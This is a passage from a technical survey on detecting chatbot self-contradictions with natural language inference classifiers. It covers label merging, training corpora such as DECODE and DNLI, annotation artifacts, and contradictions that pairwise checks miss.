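A second argument is that most good replies are neutral towards most earlier utterances. A speaker who has mentioned a job may go on to talk about a dog, a film or the weather, which the earlier remark neither entails nor contradicts. Entailment mostly occurs when someone repeats or generalises an earlier remark, and a chatbot that did little else would be tedious. There seems to be no published count of neutral pairs, but the vast majority of pairs are clearly not contradictions. Zheng and colleagues read 200 conversations with two chatbots and found roughly one contradiction in each, over about 30 turns. Thirty replies by one speaker form 435 pairs. Some of the contradictions were not between two replies, but even if all had been, more than 99% of the pairs would normally be free of contradiction.

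This argument justifies treating neutral pairs as acceptable, and it rules out the older merge of neutral with contradiction, which would flag nearly every reply in an ordinary conversation. It gives less reason to train on merged labels, since a three-label model would also leave neutral pairs unflagged.

The practical argument is that merging lets developers pool datasets. DECODE's conversations have two labels, and splitting the non-contradictory ones into entailment and neutral would mean paying people to read them all again. Going from three labels to two takes one line of code. Nie and colleagues used this to combine DECODE with four three-label corpora. The results were mixed:

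| Method and test set | Trained on DECODE only | Trained on all five corpora |
|---|---|---|
| Utterance-based, main test | 93.2% | 94.2% |
| Utterance-based, human-bot | 84.7% | 83.6% |
| Whole-history, main test | 96.9% | 97.5% |
| Whole-history, human-bot | 70.0% | 77.1% |

Pooling clearly helped the whole-history method on chatbot conversations. The utterance-based method is still better there, but with the extra data it classified about eight fewer of the 764 conversations correctly.

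Zheng and colleagues had more success by training in stages. Classifiers trained only on Chinese NLI data with merged labels reached 64% to 66% accuracy on their conversations, where always answering "non-contradiction" would score about 63%. Adding this data as a first stage, before training on the conversations, raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points for each of three encoders. Merging the labels made this sequence convenient because the task is the same in both stages.

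Pooling doesn't strictly require merged labels, however. A three-label model can learn from a DECODE conversation marked as non-contradictory if its penalty there is

$$L = -\ln(p_E + p_N)$$

and the usual penalty applies wherever the data has all three labels. The model is then free to divide the probability between entailment and neutral as it likes on DECODE, and learns the difference elsewhere. Merging is simpler, and for a detector that only ever reports conflicts the simplicity may be worth more than the extra label.

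### The trouble with neutral

Another reason to merge the labels is that neutral is a poor category. Entailment and contradiction each name a relation between two texts, whereas neutral covers every other pair. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo, 2026) lists some of these: pairs on unrelated subjects, pairs where the hypothesis is more specific than the premise, and pairs where something about how people use language, rather than what the words mean, blocks the inference. In a conversation, "I have a pet" followed by "I love hiking" would be an example of the first kind, and followed by "I have a dog" an example of the second. A consistency check doesn't need to distinguish them, because neither reply conflicts with the first statement.

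Annotators disagree about neutral more than about the other labels. In *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023) report that in two large NLI corpora, neutral is the most common label among pairs on which fewer than 80% of annotators agreed, and the least common among pairs with perfect agreement. They partly blame the instructions, which describe neutral as "neither" in one dataset and as something that "might be correct" in others. They also argue that the label covers both true neutrals, where the annotator finds no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction, and conflicting neutrals, where there are strong reasons for both.

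Merging entailment and neutral removes part of this disagreement between annotators. In one pair from Bowman and colleagues' corpus, the premise is that a lady is holding a lamp that is turned on, and the hypothesis is that she is lighting a dark room. Two annotators chose contradiction, two chose neutral and one chose entailment. No label has a majority, and developers usually leave such pairs out of the training data. If they merge the two labels before counting the votes, non-contradiction wins by three to two. Five votes on two labels always produce a majority, so every pair becomes usable.

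Merging resolves disagreement between entailment and neutral, but not between neutral and contradiction, so it doesn't help when two of five people see a contradiction and the other three don't. A contradiction detector depends on the boundary between neutral and contradiction, which is also unclear. Nighojkar and colleagues re-examined a dataset in which people used a slider to rate how likely a hypothesis was, from "impossible" to "very likely". Ratings for neutral pairs covered the whole scale, with a cluster near "impossible", where contradictions belong. Ratings differed widely even between two pairs that had each received four votes for neutral and one for contradiction. Raters gave 0.01 to the hypothesis that a singer performing on stage was on American Idol, and 0.89 to the hypothesis that a boy playing in a kiddie pool was cooling off during the summer. Some of this confusion may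 come from the slider, since nobody told the raters where to put a hypothesis that was merely unsupported.

Nighojkar and colleagues respond to the same problem by arguing for more labels. They trained five encoders on several four-label schemes. Splitting neutral into pairs with high and low agreement worked better than putting all the disputed pairs into a fourth class, but so did splitting entailment or contradiction. The experiment is mainly evidence against a class for disputed pairs, and it doesn't test the two-label scheme. Someone studying how people reason also has more reason to want fine distinctions than someone trying to detect a chatbot's contradictions.

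Results from classifiers also give only mixed support to the complaints about neutral. In *Tree Matching Networks for Natural Language Inference* (2025), a model that compares grammatical structures found 65% of the neutral pairs, against 81% of the contradictions and 79% of the entailments. Some of the gap comes from the model's design, which places neutral halfway between high and low similarity, a vaguer target than either extreme. The classifier that Torres-Moreno and colleagues built from 17 hand-designed features did best on neutral, with an F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.81 for contradiction and 0.78 for entailment.

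The classifier's overall accuracy was 83% with three labels and 96% on a version of the test without neutral pairs. The second figure comes from removing neutral pairs, so it doesn't measure the effect of merging them with entailment. A detector in use will constantly meet neutral pairs and must avoid mistaking them for contradictions. The effect of merging can be calculated from the reported precision and recall for contradiction. The test has 4,906 pairs, 712 of them contradictions. With a recall of 78% and a precision of 85%, the classifier missed about 157 contradictions and raised about 98 false alarms. Its other mistakes, about 590 of roughly 845, all confused entailment with neutral. Converting its three-label answers to two labels would therefore raise accuracy from 83% to about 95%.

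So about 70% of the errors are confusions between entailment and neutral, a distinction the task doesn't need, which is a good reason not to judge a contradiction detector by its three-label accuracy. But the higher two-label accuracy comes entirely from merging the labels. The classifier would still find the same contradictions and miss the same 22%.

### Checking for support and checking for conflict

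How to group the three labels depends on what the earlier text is for. A summary should contain only what its source supports, because the reader can't tell which parts didn't come from the source. In a conversation, speakers can add new information, and a reply that added nothing to what the speaker had already said would usually be pointless.

The difference is easy to see with one premise and three possible replies, the last taken from DECODE and the others invented.

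| After "I am a stay at home mom." | NLI label | Supported by the premise? | Free of conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have at least one child. | Entailment | Yes | Yes |
| I love hiking. | Neutral | No | Yes |
| I don't have any kids yet. | Contradiction | No | No |

The case for merging the labels depends on the neutral example in the middle row. A chatbot that has said it is a stay-at-home mom can add that it loves hiking as part of ordinary conversation, but the same detail would be an invention in a summary of an article about a stay-at-home mom that never mentioned hiking.

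In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) assembled a benchmark for checking summaries from six existing datasets. They followed the stricter rule of counting a summary as inconsistent if it adds background information that is accurate but absent from the document. They distinguish this from fact-checking, where the usual labels are supported, refuted and not enough information. A fact-checker needs all three because a claim without evidence calls for more searching, while a refuted claim does not. *Using contradictions improves question answering systems* (2022) makes a similar point about question answering, that researchers learn little about what contradiction contributes from a classifier that only separates entailed from non-entailed answers.

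The method that Laban and colleagues used looks much like the utterance-based one. It pairs every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary, scores each pair with an NLI model and takes a maximum. But it takes the maximum of the entailment scores, which reverses the logic. Writing $d_i$ for the document's sentences and $s_j$ for the summary's, an ideal check for support requires

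$$\text{for every } s_j \text{ there is some } d_i \text{ that entails } s_j$$

whereas the check for self-contradiction, with earlier utterances $u_i$ and a reply $u_n$, requires

$$\text{there is no } u_i \text{ that contradicts } u_n$$

A summary sentence counts as supported if it has one good match in the document. In one example, the best entailment scores for three summary sentences are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and the unsupported third sentence lowers the average from 0.985 to 0.67. A longer document offers more possible matches, so extra text can only raise a sentence's score, whereas extra turns in a conversation can only make a reply look worse. A developer who reuses a threshold from one task in the other has to allow for this difference as well as the different label.

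Laban and colleagues also tested which of the three scores are worth keeping. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries. With their best NLI model, it was 74.4% using only entailment scores, 72.5% using only contradiction scores, 71.2% using only neutral scores, and 74.0% using all three. With another NLI model, it was 69.2% using either entailment or contradiction scores alone, and 55.8% using only neutral scores.

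Entailment was, as expected, the best single score in the best system, but contradiction came surprisingly close. This is partly because the three probabilities sum to 1, so a document sentence that strongly entails a summary sentence must also have a low contradiction score. Laban and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that summarisers' errors come mostly from adding things that aren't in the source, and these wrong additions may often conflict with the document. The choice of label made a difference of about two points, much less than the theoretical contrast implies. Using all three scores never improved on entailment alone by more than half a point, which gives some indirect support for two labels. However, the test used news summaries, in which almost every sentence is about the same events as the document, whereas most pairs of utterances in a conversation are much less closely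 related.

A chatbot that answers from documents needs support for its claims about them, and it must not contradict what it said earlier. For a persona, designers will usually want to check for contradictions, since a bot whose persona mentions a dog may also claim to play the piano. Checking for support makes more sense when the persona is meant to be complete, as for a company's assistant that should promise only what its instructions allow.

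### What the merged label hides

A two-label detector gives the same label to a reply that agrees with an earlier statement and a reply that has nothing to do with it. This doesn't matter for many purposes, but suppose a user asks the stay-at-home mom bot what it said about its job. A reply that it looks after its children at home shows that the bot has kept track of the conversation. If it replies that it loves hiking, it hasn't answered the question. The detector labels both replies as non-contradictions, so they would look equally good to a developer reading the scores. A three-label model might tell them apart by labelling the first as entailment and the second as neutral.

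Real chatbots dodge in this way. When Zheng and colleagues built their benchmark, they asked annotators to mark replies that failed to answer the question, for instance by abruptly changing the subject. On average, these made up 4% of one chatbot's replies and 9% of the other's. When the question concerned something the user had said earlier, the shares rose to 16% and 22%. Zheng and colleagues then removed those conversations, which makes the labels cleaner but means that accuracy on the benchmark doesn't measure how a detector handles evasive replies. A chatbot that answered every question with a vague remark could get an excellent consistency score.

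Keeping the neutral label would solve only part of this problem. Most good replies are also neutral, so the label can't distinguish an evasive reply from a welcome change of subject. Whether a reply answers a question depends mainly on the question, which the utterance-based method doesn't take as input. A separate relevance check would work better than a third label.

Merging also unbalances the training data. A corpus with equal numbers of each label, such as Bowman and colleagues', ends up with one contradiction for every two non-contradictions, so a classifier that never reported a contradiction would be right two thirds of the time. On the test set that Torres-Moreno and colleagues used, where contradictions are scarcer, it would be right 85% of the time, which makes the 95% calculated above less impressive. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on each label.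 Their classifier found 78% of the contradictions and correctly labeled about 98% of the other pairs, so its balanced accuracy on the merged task is about 88%.

The ratio affects the threshold as well. A well-calibrated classifier combines the evidence in a pair with how common each label was in training:

$$\frac{p_C}{1 - p_C} = \frac{P(\text{pair} \mid \text{contradiction})}{P(\text{pair} \mid \text{non-contradiction})} \times \frac{1}{2}$$

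Contradictions make up a third of the training pairs in merged NLI corpora, so a classifier trained on them gives a pair a score of at least 0.5 only if the pair is at least twice as typical of contradictions as of non-contradictions. That threshold is too strict for a test where half of the pairs are contradictions, and the best threshold there is one third. DECODE's tests are balanced and its default threshold is 0.5, which may put these classifiers at some disadvantage, although taking the highest score over several pairs makes them more likely to report a contradiction. A three-label model whose entailment and neutral probabilities are added together has the same bias, because contradictions were also a third of its training data.

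Developers can restore the balance by counting each contradiction twice in the penalty or by leaving out half of the other pairs. Either would probably help on a balanced benchmark. But in the conversations that Zheng and colleagues read, only about one reply in 30 was contradictory, so even a ratio of one to two greatly overstates how common contradictions are. A classifier trained on equal numbers would raise more false alarms in use.

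## What the classifier learns from: training data and transfer

Nie and colleagues trained the same detector on several corpora and tested every version on the same conversations with chatbots. Accuracy ranged from 70.5% to 84.7%, depending only on the training data. The corpora differ in what counts as a contradiction and in who wrote the contradictory sentences, and both differences affect what a pair classifier learns.

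### Two captions for one photo

SNLI, the photo-caption corpus of Bowman and colleagues, supplies about 550,000 training pairs. Workers saw the captions but not the photos. Their instructions used the example of two dogs running through a field, which can't also be sitting on a couch, to explain contradiction. That is true at the moment of the photo, but the same dogs could sit down a minute later.

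Bowman and colleagues had both sentences in a pair describe the same photo because no general rule about whether sentences share an event works well. If sentences can describe different events, almost no sentences contradict each other except broad general claims. Requiring every pair to describe the same event makes "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because no single event is both. The older entailment competitions did not assume a shared event, and *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018) notes that they would have counted such pairs as neutral.

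In one SNLI pair, the premise is "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" and the hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five annotators chose contradiction. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* that the label would probably be neutral if the sentences could be about different roads.

SNLI treats paired sentences as descriptions of the same photo, so it gives a classifier little reason to learn that two statements may refer to different times. "I'm walking the dog" and "I'm making dinner" would contradict each other as captions of one photo, but someone who says the first and later the second in a conversation has moved on to another activity.

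Two later corpora widened the range of texts but kept a similar definition of contradiction. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, a corpus of 433,000 pairs with premises from ten kinds of English, including telephone calls and face-to-face conversation. For a contradiction, workers wrote a sentence that was "definitely incorrect about the situation or event in the line". One premise is "Met my first girlfriend that way", and the contradictory hypothesis is "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later". The premise comes from a real conversation, but a worker wrote the hypothesis, and the speaker did not go on to say it.

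The other corpus, ANLI, was built to be difficult (Nie, Williams and colleagues, *Adversarial NLI*, 2019). A worker received a passage and a label and wrote hypotheses until a model chose the wrong label or the worker ran out of tries. Other people then checked the hypotheses that had fooled the model. There were three rounds, each against a stronger model. The third round has about 100,000 training pairs and includes passages from news, fiction, court hearings and presidential debates. The DECODE experiments used only the third round because it contains some examples related to dialogue.

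Chen and colleagues tested how well classifiers trained on these corpora handle two texts about different things. They paired factual claims with Wikipedia sentences, mostly from pages about something else, and labelled 1,143 pairs by hand. For example, they paired the claim that Wales has a large region rich in coal with a sentence about deposits of rare-earth elements. A model trained on SNLI found 62 of the 66 real contradictions, but it also wrongly marked about 680 other pairs as contradictions. Only 8% of the pairs it marked were real contradictions, compared with 11% for a model trained on MNLI and 19% for one trained on ANLI.

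These figures overstate the problem for ordinary text. Chen and colleagues kept only pairs for which another NLI model had already predicted entailment or contradiction, so easy neutral pairs were missing. The task was also fact-checking rather than conversation. But a detector that compares a reply with twenty earlier utterances, most of them about other subjects, has many chances to make the same mistake.

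Changing the training data helped a little. Chen and colleagues removed entailment and contradiction pairs whose two sentences shared few words, since annotators had probably relied on the shared-event assumption to label them. For a model trained on a mixture of five corpora, precision on contradictions rose from 15.8% to 20.3%, while recall fell from 92.4% to 84.8%.

### Clues in the wording

A classifier can also get many SNLI labels right without the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67% of SNLI's test pairs and about 53% of MNLI's correctly. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35%.

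The clues come from the habits of people who had to write many hypotheses quickly. Besides using "no" and "nobody", they often contradicted a caption by writing that the person was sleeping, which rules out almost any other activity. Cats are common in contradictions, probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Such patterns still concern people who train on this data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was labeled a contradiction.

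Full NLI models seem to use these clues even though they are given both texts. Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test set into pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs it got wrong. ESIM, a strong model at the time, scored 92.6% on the first group and 71.3% on the second, though the gap may be partly because the second group is harder for other reasons. Removing the easy pairs from the training data is not a simple fix. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word remains only in entailment and neutral pairs and becomes a clue to those labels instead.

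This shortcut could make the classifier flag consistent chatbot replies as contradictions. For example, "never" is typical of contradictions in MNLI, so the classifier might flag "I have never been to Spain" whatever the speaker said before. *Adversarial NLI* reports that hypothesis-only models do poorly on ANLI's test sets, so ANLI's harder collection method seems to have reduced the problem.

### Labels from facts

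Welleck and colleagues built Dialogue NLI (DNLI) from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which each speaker has a persona, without asking anyone to write contradictions. Workers summarised the main fact in each of the 10,832 persona sentences as a triple of two entities and the relation between them. "I have a pet dog" becomes (i, have_pet, dog). A program then attached triples to utterances whose wording was close enough, for example because they contained the second entity.

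Simple rules turn these triples into labels. Two sentences with the same triple form an entailment pair. Neutral pairs combine independent facts, such as owning a car and having pets, or include an utterance with no personal fact, such as "how are you today?" Contradictions come from three kinds of swap.

| Swap | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Relation (dislike becomes like) | i really do not enjoy preparing food ... | i like to cook ... |
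| Entity (short becomes tall) | height is missing from my stature . | i am 7 foot tall . |
| Number (3 becomes 4) | i have a brother and 3 sisters . | i have a brother and four sisters . |

The program creates relation and entity swaps by pairing existing sentences, but it creates number swaps by replacing the number in a sentence with a random one. Number swaps address a weakness that Shil and Samui still list among the common failures of NLI classifiers in long dialogue. However, only 9% of the 110,110 contradictions in the training set are number swaps, while 71% are entity swaps.

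The rules depend on some doubtful assumptions. For certain relations, including a person's previous profession, the rules treat any two different entities as contradictory. "I used to be a nurse" and "I used to be a teacher" would count as a contradiction, although many people have had both jobs.

To get a more reliable test, Welleck and colleagues asked three workers to label each of the 16,500 test pairs and kept the pairs where at least two agreed with the rule's label. This left 12,376 pairs, known as the gold test. A quarter of the test pairs failed the check, as did a third of the entity swaps. The training pairs had no such check, so a similar share of their labels is probably doubtful.

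On the gold test, ESIM trained on DNLI labeled 92.45% of the pairs correctly. InferSent, which encodes the two sentences separately, scored 89.96% when trained on DNLI but only 47.03% when trained on SNLI. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.96%. A version of InferSent trained on only the hypotheses from DNLI scored 51.52%, higher than the version trained on full SNLI pairs.

The hypothesis-only score also shows that a hypothesis's wording still helps predict its label, though less than in SNLI. ESIM scored 99.69% when it received the triples instead of the sentences, as expected, since the rules compute the labels from the triples. The test therefore largely measures whether a model can recognise a personal fact in informal wording. It can't measure how a model handles conflicts that the list of relations leaves out.

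### Contradictions written to order

DECODE covers a wider range of contradictions because people wrote them freely. Nie and colleagues took conversations from four existing collections, including chats about Wikipedia topics and emotional experiences. A worker read part of a conversation and continued it with one or two utterances, so that the last speaker contradicted something they had said before. The worker then marked all the utterances involved in the contradiction.

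Workers first had to pass a test of five conversations, and each could contribute at most 20 examples. This produced 17,713 contradicting conversations. The 4,121 used for development and testing had each been checked by three more people, who all agreed that there was a contradiction. The training examples did not need such agreement. To balance the labels, Nie and colleagues added an equal number of non-contradicting conversations from the same four collections.

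This procedure creates the shortcut that led to errors in the whole-history method, because only the contradictory conversations have endings that were written specially. In SNLI, workers wrote the hypotheses for all three labels, so the clues come from how they wrote for each label.

The limit of 20 examples per worker keeps any one person's style from dominating the data, but it doesn't remove habits that the task encourages in everyone. A cleaner design would have asked workers to write consistent endings as well, so that both labels contained purpose-written text and a classifier gained less from recognising it. DNLI largely avoids the problem because its sentences come from people who weren't trying to contradict anything, but it only covers facts that fit its triples.

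### The same detector with different training data

Nie and colleagues compared the corpora by training the utterance-based method on each, always with RoBERTa as the encoder.

| Training data | Main test | Human-bot test |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 77.40% | 73.17% |
| DNLI | 76.54% | 75.26% |
| ANLI, third round | 81.59% | 70.52% |
| All of the above | 86.67% | 77.36% |
| DECODE | 93.19% | 84.69% |
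| All of the above and DECODE | 94.19% | 83.64% |

DECODE is the most useful corpus for this task. A classifier trained on the other four corpora combined, about 1.35 million pairs, scored 7 points lower on chatbot conversations than one trained on DECODE's 27,184 conversations.

Training on DECODE beats training on the next best single source by 11.6 points on the main test. Part of that lead arises because the same procedure produced the training and test examples. The human-bot test is fairer because chatbots wrote its contradictions, and the lead there is 9.4 points. If the classifier had mostly learned the style of purpose-written endings, the lead should have shrunk much more.

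Of the other sources, ANLI is the best on contradictions written by people and the worst on those produced by chatbots, while the reverse is true of DNLI. One possible reason is that the chatbots often contradicted themselves about personal facts, such as jobs and children, which are what DNLI covers.

The corpora also lead to different kinds of error when a detector lists earlier utterances as evidence. With SNLI and MNLI, the detector found 84.6% of the utterances that workers had marked, but only 63.3% of the utterances it listed were correct. With DNLI, 85.1% were correct, but it found only 61.2% of those that workers had marked. One would expect this pattern from a caption corpus that trains classifiers to treat unrelated events as contradictory and a persona corpus that covers a narrow range of facts. Training on SNLI and MNLI gave both the right label and exactly the right evidence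 for just 47.7% of conversations, less than the 50% that a detector would have scored by never reporting a contradiction.

### Contradictions from real chatbots

None of these corpora includes contradictions produced by chatbots in its training data. Nie and colleagues had collected 382 contradictory chatbot replies, but only for testing. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, set out to collect enough for training.

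Most replies are consistent, so the researchers looked for situations that make contradictions more likely. Half of a sample of 50 contradictory replies from the human-bot test came after a follow-up question, which asks for more detail about something the other speaker has said. In one example, a speaker mentions hurting a toe doing ballet, and the other asks whether they practise ballet often. One chatbot, replying as the first speaker, said it didn't do ballet and had only been watching a performance.

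To find such questions automatically, Sato and colleagues used BlenderBot to estimate how likely a question is in different versions of the conversation. Let $C$ be the conversation, $u_q$ the utterance with the question, $u_r$ an earlier utterance by the other speaker, and $r$ the statement in $u_r$ that the question may refer to. Their score is

$$\frac{P(u_q \mid C \text{ without } u_q \text{ and the utterances between } u_r \text{ and } u_q)}{P(u_q \mid C \text{ without } u_q \text{ and } r)}$$

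If the question follows up on $r$, it remains likely directly after $u_r$, so the numerator stays high. Without $r$, the question has no apparent prompt and becomes less likely, so the denominator falls. For example, a question about ballet practice makes much more sense after the remark about the toe than without it.

In a trial with questions about a statement three utterances earlier, at least two of ten workers saw a contradiction in 20.1% of the replies to high-scoring questions, compared with 11.0% of the replies to randomly chosen ones. Sato and colleagues then selected 4,350 conversations and collected a reply to each from eight chatbots, including several versions of BlenderBot, Meta's Opt-66B and ChatGPT.

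Three workers judged each reply. It counted as contradictory if at least two saw a contradiction and as consistent if none did. This gave 10,503 contradictory and 17,271 consistent replies. About a fifth of all the replies were excluded because only one worker saw a contradiction. Contradictions made up 58% of the labelled replies from BlenderBot 2 but only 3% of ChatGPT's, or 113 replies. Almost all the contradictions therefore come from weaker systems, and it is uncertain how well a detector trained on this data would work on current ones.

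Chatbots also contradicted themselves within a single reply, which people asked to write contradictions did not do. Opt-66B, for example, said that it had been to a place before and that the place was in a country it had never visited. Sato and colleagues found such conflicts in 8% to 24% of the contradictions they sampled from seven of the chatbots. They found none in ChatGPT's sample or in 200 human-written contradictions from DECODE.

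### Human-written or chatbot-written training data

Sato and colleagues trained one RoBERTa detector on their own collection and another on a sample of DECODE, using 16,046 examples for each. They trained a third on all of DECODE's contradictions, which gave it almost twice as many examples. To test the first detector on a chatbot's replies from the collection, they trained it without that chatbot's replies. Where a test has separate scores for each chatbot, the table gives their average.

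| Test | Sato collection | DECODE sample | All of DECODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictions written by people (DECODE main test) | 84.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Replies from the Sato collection | 74.9% | 59.4% | 61.3% |
| New replies in two other dialogue collections | 73.9% | 58.8% | 60.8% |
| DECODE human-bot test | 78.7% | 74.9% | 82.9% |

A detector can evidently do very well on contradictions written by people but little better than chance on some written by chatbots. Sato and colleagues conclude that training on chatbots' own contradictions works better. The comparison is less fair than it looks, though, because they had each chatbot generate 100 candidate replies to a question and used Nie and colleagues' DECODE detector to pick the one most likely to be a contradiction.

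This was an efficient way to find contradictions, but even the consistent replies are ones that a DECODE detector had flagged as possible contradictions. A new detector trained on DECODE will tend to wrongly flag the same replies. The new replies from two other dialogue collections went through the same selection, so they aren't an independent check.

The human-bot test did not involve this selection. On that test, the detector trained on the Sato collection scored about 4 points higher than the one trained on the DECODE sample, but about 4 points lower than the one trained on all of DECODE. Sato and colleagues suggest that DECODE has an advantage on this test because both contain conversations between strangers meeting for the first time. Chatbots' own errors therefore seem to be better training data when the amount of data is equal, but the size of the benefit is unclear.

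Sato and colleagues also formed their training pairs differently, matching each contradictory reply with the statement it contradicts and each consistent reply with a random earlier utterance by the same speaker. Many of the consistent pairs are therefore about unrelated subjects, which teaches a classifier not to treat unrelated statements as conflicting, a habit that training on SNLI may encourage. But the classifier could instead learn to treat a shared subject as a sign of contradiction, because pairs on the same subject are now more likely to be contradictory. The tests on the collection itself guard against this shortcut by pairing every reply with the statement that the question was about.

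### Newer training sets

Newer work has mostly used these datasets for other purposes or built data for related tasks. *MoCoRP* (2025), which aims to make replies fit a persona, still describes DNLI and DECODE as the datasets for consistency in dialogue. *VISTA* used the Sato collection to test general language models, including in the comparison where seeing the whole conversation made a large difference.

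Language models now also write much of the data. *ConsistentChat* (2025) contains about 15,000 generated conversations, but they are meant for training chatbots to be consistent, so they contain no contradictions for a detector to learn from. *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (2026) used language models to write deliberately inconsistent conversations about tasks such as bookings, but only to evaluate a detector.

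*Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to DECODE, but it concerns the user instead of the chatbot. Its training set contains 2,487 conversations in which the user's last message may conflict with an earlier request. In one example, a user asks for a trip suitable for a wife and kids and later adds a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. The labels are normal dialogue, explicit revision and implicit conflict, so a user who openly changes their mind isn't treated as inconsistent.

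Wang and colleagues' method, like DNLI's, starts from structured facts. A language model lists the user's requirements, invents an incompatible one and writes a natural message that implies it. The model then checks each example, and the researchers discard those that fail or receive a low confidence score. Two reviewers agreed with 93% and 95% of the labels on 100 of the remaining examples. After training on this data, Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, did better on a human-labelled benchmark than Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger general model. Suitable training data can therefore still let a small classifier beat a larger model, at least on this narrow task.

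The training set has the same imbalance as DECODE. Messages labelled as normal come from real users, while a language model wrote those labelled as revisions or conflicts, so a classifier could learn to tell the two kinds of writing apart. Wang and colleagues were concerned about superficial cues and added a training reward for identifying the two conflicting requirements. DECODE's workers had marked similar evidence, which could be used to train a detector of chatbots' contradictions in the same way.

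## Contradictions that a pair of utterances does not show

Better training data doesn't help a classifier when the two utterances it receives don't show the contradiction. The utterance-based method relies on Welleck and colleagues' assumption that every self-contradiction lies between two utterances by the same speaker, and it needs those utterances to make sense by themselves. Nie and colleagues concede that they don't when one speaker's pronoun refers to something the other speaker mentioned. The method also misses several other kinds of contradiction, and it can flag consistent replies whose meaning depends on the missing context.

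### Answers without their questions

Zheng and colleagues introduce CDCONV, their benchmark of Chinese conversations, with two examples that a pair classifier would probably get wrong. In the first, a chatbot answers two questions about noodles with "I love to eat rice!" and then "I dislike!" The replies are consistent because the bot dislikes noodles, not rice, but they look contradictory without the questions. In the second, the bot is asked which animals it likes and answers "Dogs, cats", then later says that it dislikes cats. This is a contradiction, but without the question, "Dogs, cats" is not a claim that the later reply could contradict.

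Changing the threshold can't correct both errors, because lowering it makes a false alarm on the rice pair more likely, and raising it makes the detector more likely to miss the conflict about cats.

Pronouns and omitted words cause the same problem. In one of DECODE's English conversations, a bot calls itself a huge fan of Star Wars. The user then says they have never seen a Star Wars movie, and the bot answers "Neither have I." Anyone who reads the conversation notices the conflict, but a classifier that receives only the bot's two utterances lacks the user's message, which shows what the bot hasn't done. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Bot Response Contradiction Detection via Utterance Rewriting*, found that 58% of a sample of utterances from these human-bot conversations were incomplete in this way. About 43% contained a pronoun or similar reference, and 28% left out words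 that the listener had to supply.

### Conflict inside one reply

When a user asked one of the CDCONV chatbots whether it had children, it answered "No, I only have a daughter." The utterance-based method never compares the parts of a reply with each other, and if this had been the bot's first reply, the method would have had nothing to compare. Contradictions within a single reply made up 16% of the contradictions in the ordinary conversations that Zheng and colleagues read, and Sato and colleagues also found them in most of the chatbots they studied.

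A developer could split each reply into clauses and score every pair of clauses. That would catch some conflicts but would not reliably catch this one, because "No, I only have a daughter" is a good answer to "Do you have a son?" Splitting would also add many comparisons when an assistant writes several paragraphs, and each one can cause a false alarm.

General language models have also had trouble detecting conflicts within a single document. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) planted contradictions in sets of documents and asked four models whether the documents contained conflicting information. Llama 3.3 70B detected 89% of the conflicts between two documents but only 33% of those within one document. Claude 3 Sonnet, when told to think step by step, detected 83% and 45%, respectively. The wording of the question may have led the models to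 compare documents with one another. Much stronger models have since replaced all four.

### Answering as the other speaker

Sometimes a chatbot replies as if it were the user. Zheng and colleagues call this role confusion, and define it as a reply that fits better as the user's answer to the bot's last utterance than as the bot's answer to the user. In one case the bot says it is in the third year of junior high school and asks, "and you?" The user replies only "Emm". The bot then answers its own question, saying it is older and in the third year of senior high.

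The two school years conflict, so a pair classifier could catch that case. Other contradictions don't appear in any pair of the chatbot's utterances. In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) studied a version of BlenderBot trained to play characters in a fantasy game. Playing a kitchen helper, it asked a hunter for some meat and then described itself as "just a poor hunter". It had not mentioned its occupation in its earlier utterances, which were a greeting and a request for food. Its description conflicts with its assigned character and with what the other speaker said, but the utterance-based method takes neither as input.

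Annotators found mistaken identity in 6.5% of this bot's utterances and 35% of its conversations, compared with 1.3% of utterances by people. The utterance-level rate rose to 7.4% when the bot's input was extended from 128 to 1,024 tokens, enough for the whole conversation and the character description. Context helped detection much more. Shuster and colleagues trained classifiers to decide which of two characters had spoken a line, where guessing would be right half the time. Given only the line and no character descriptions, the classifiers were 60.3% accurate. Adding the four previous utterances raised accuracy to 87.4%, while adding all of them raised it to 86.7%, so nearly all the useful evidence was in the last four.

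Role confusion persists in much newer systems, at least when they talk to each other. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between language-model agents with different roles, mostly in business transactions. Depending on the model and the setting, agents abandoned their role and mirrored their partner in up to 70% of conversations. Advanced reasoning models did so in 32.8%, and more reasoning effort did not reduce the rate. The problem appeared after about seven turns by an agent, so a test with two or three turns would probably miss it.

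### Conflicts among three or more statements

Some sets of statements are contradictory even though any two of them are compatible. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) gives the example of three statements about a train: it arrives at either 8 or 9 a.m., it does not arrive at 8, and it does not arrive at 9. A classifier that checks two statements at a time would find no contradiction here, even if it judged every pair correctly.

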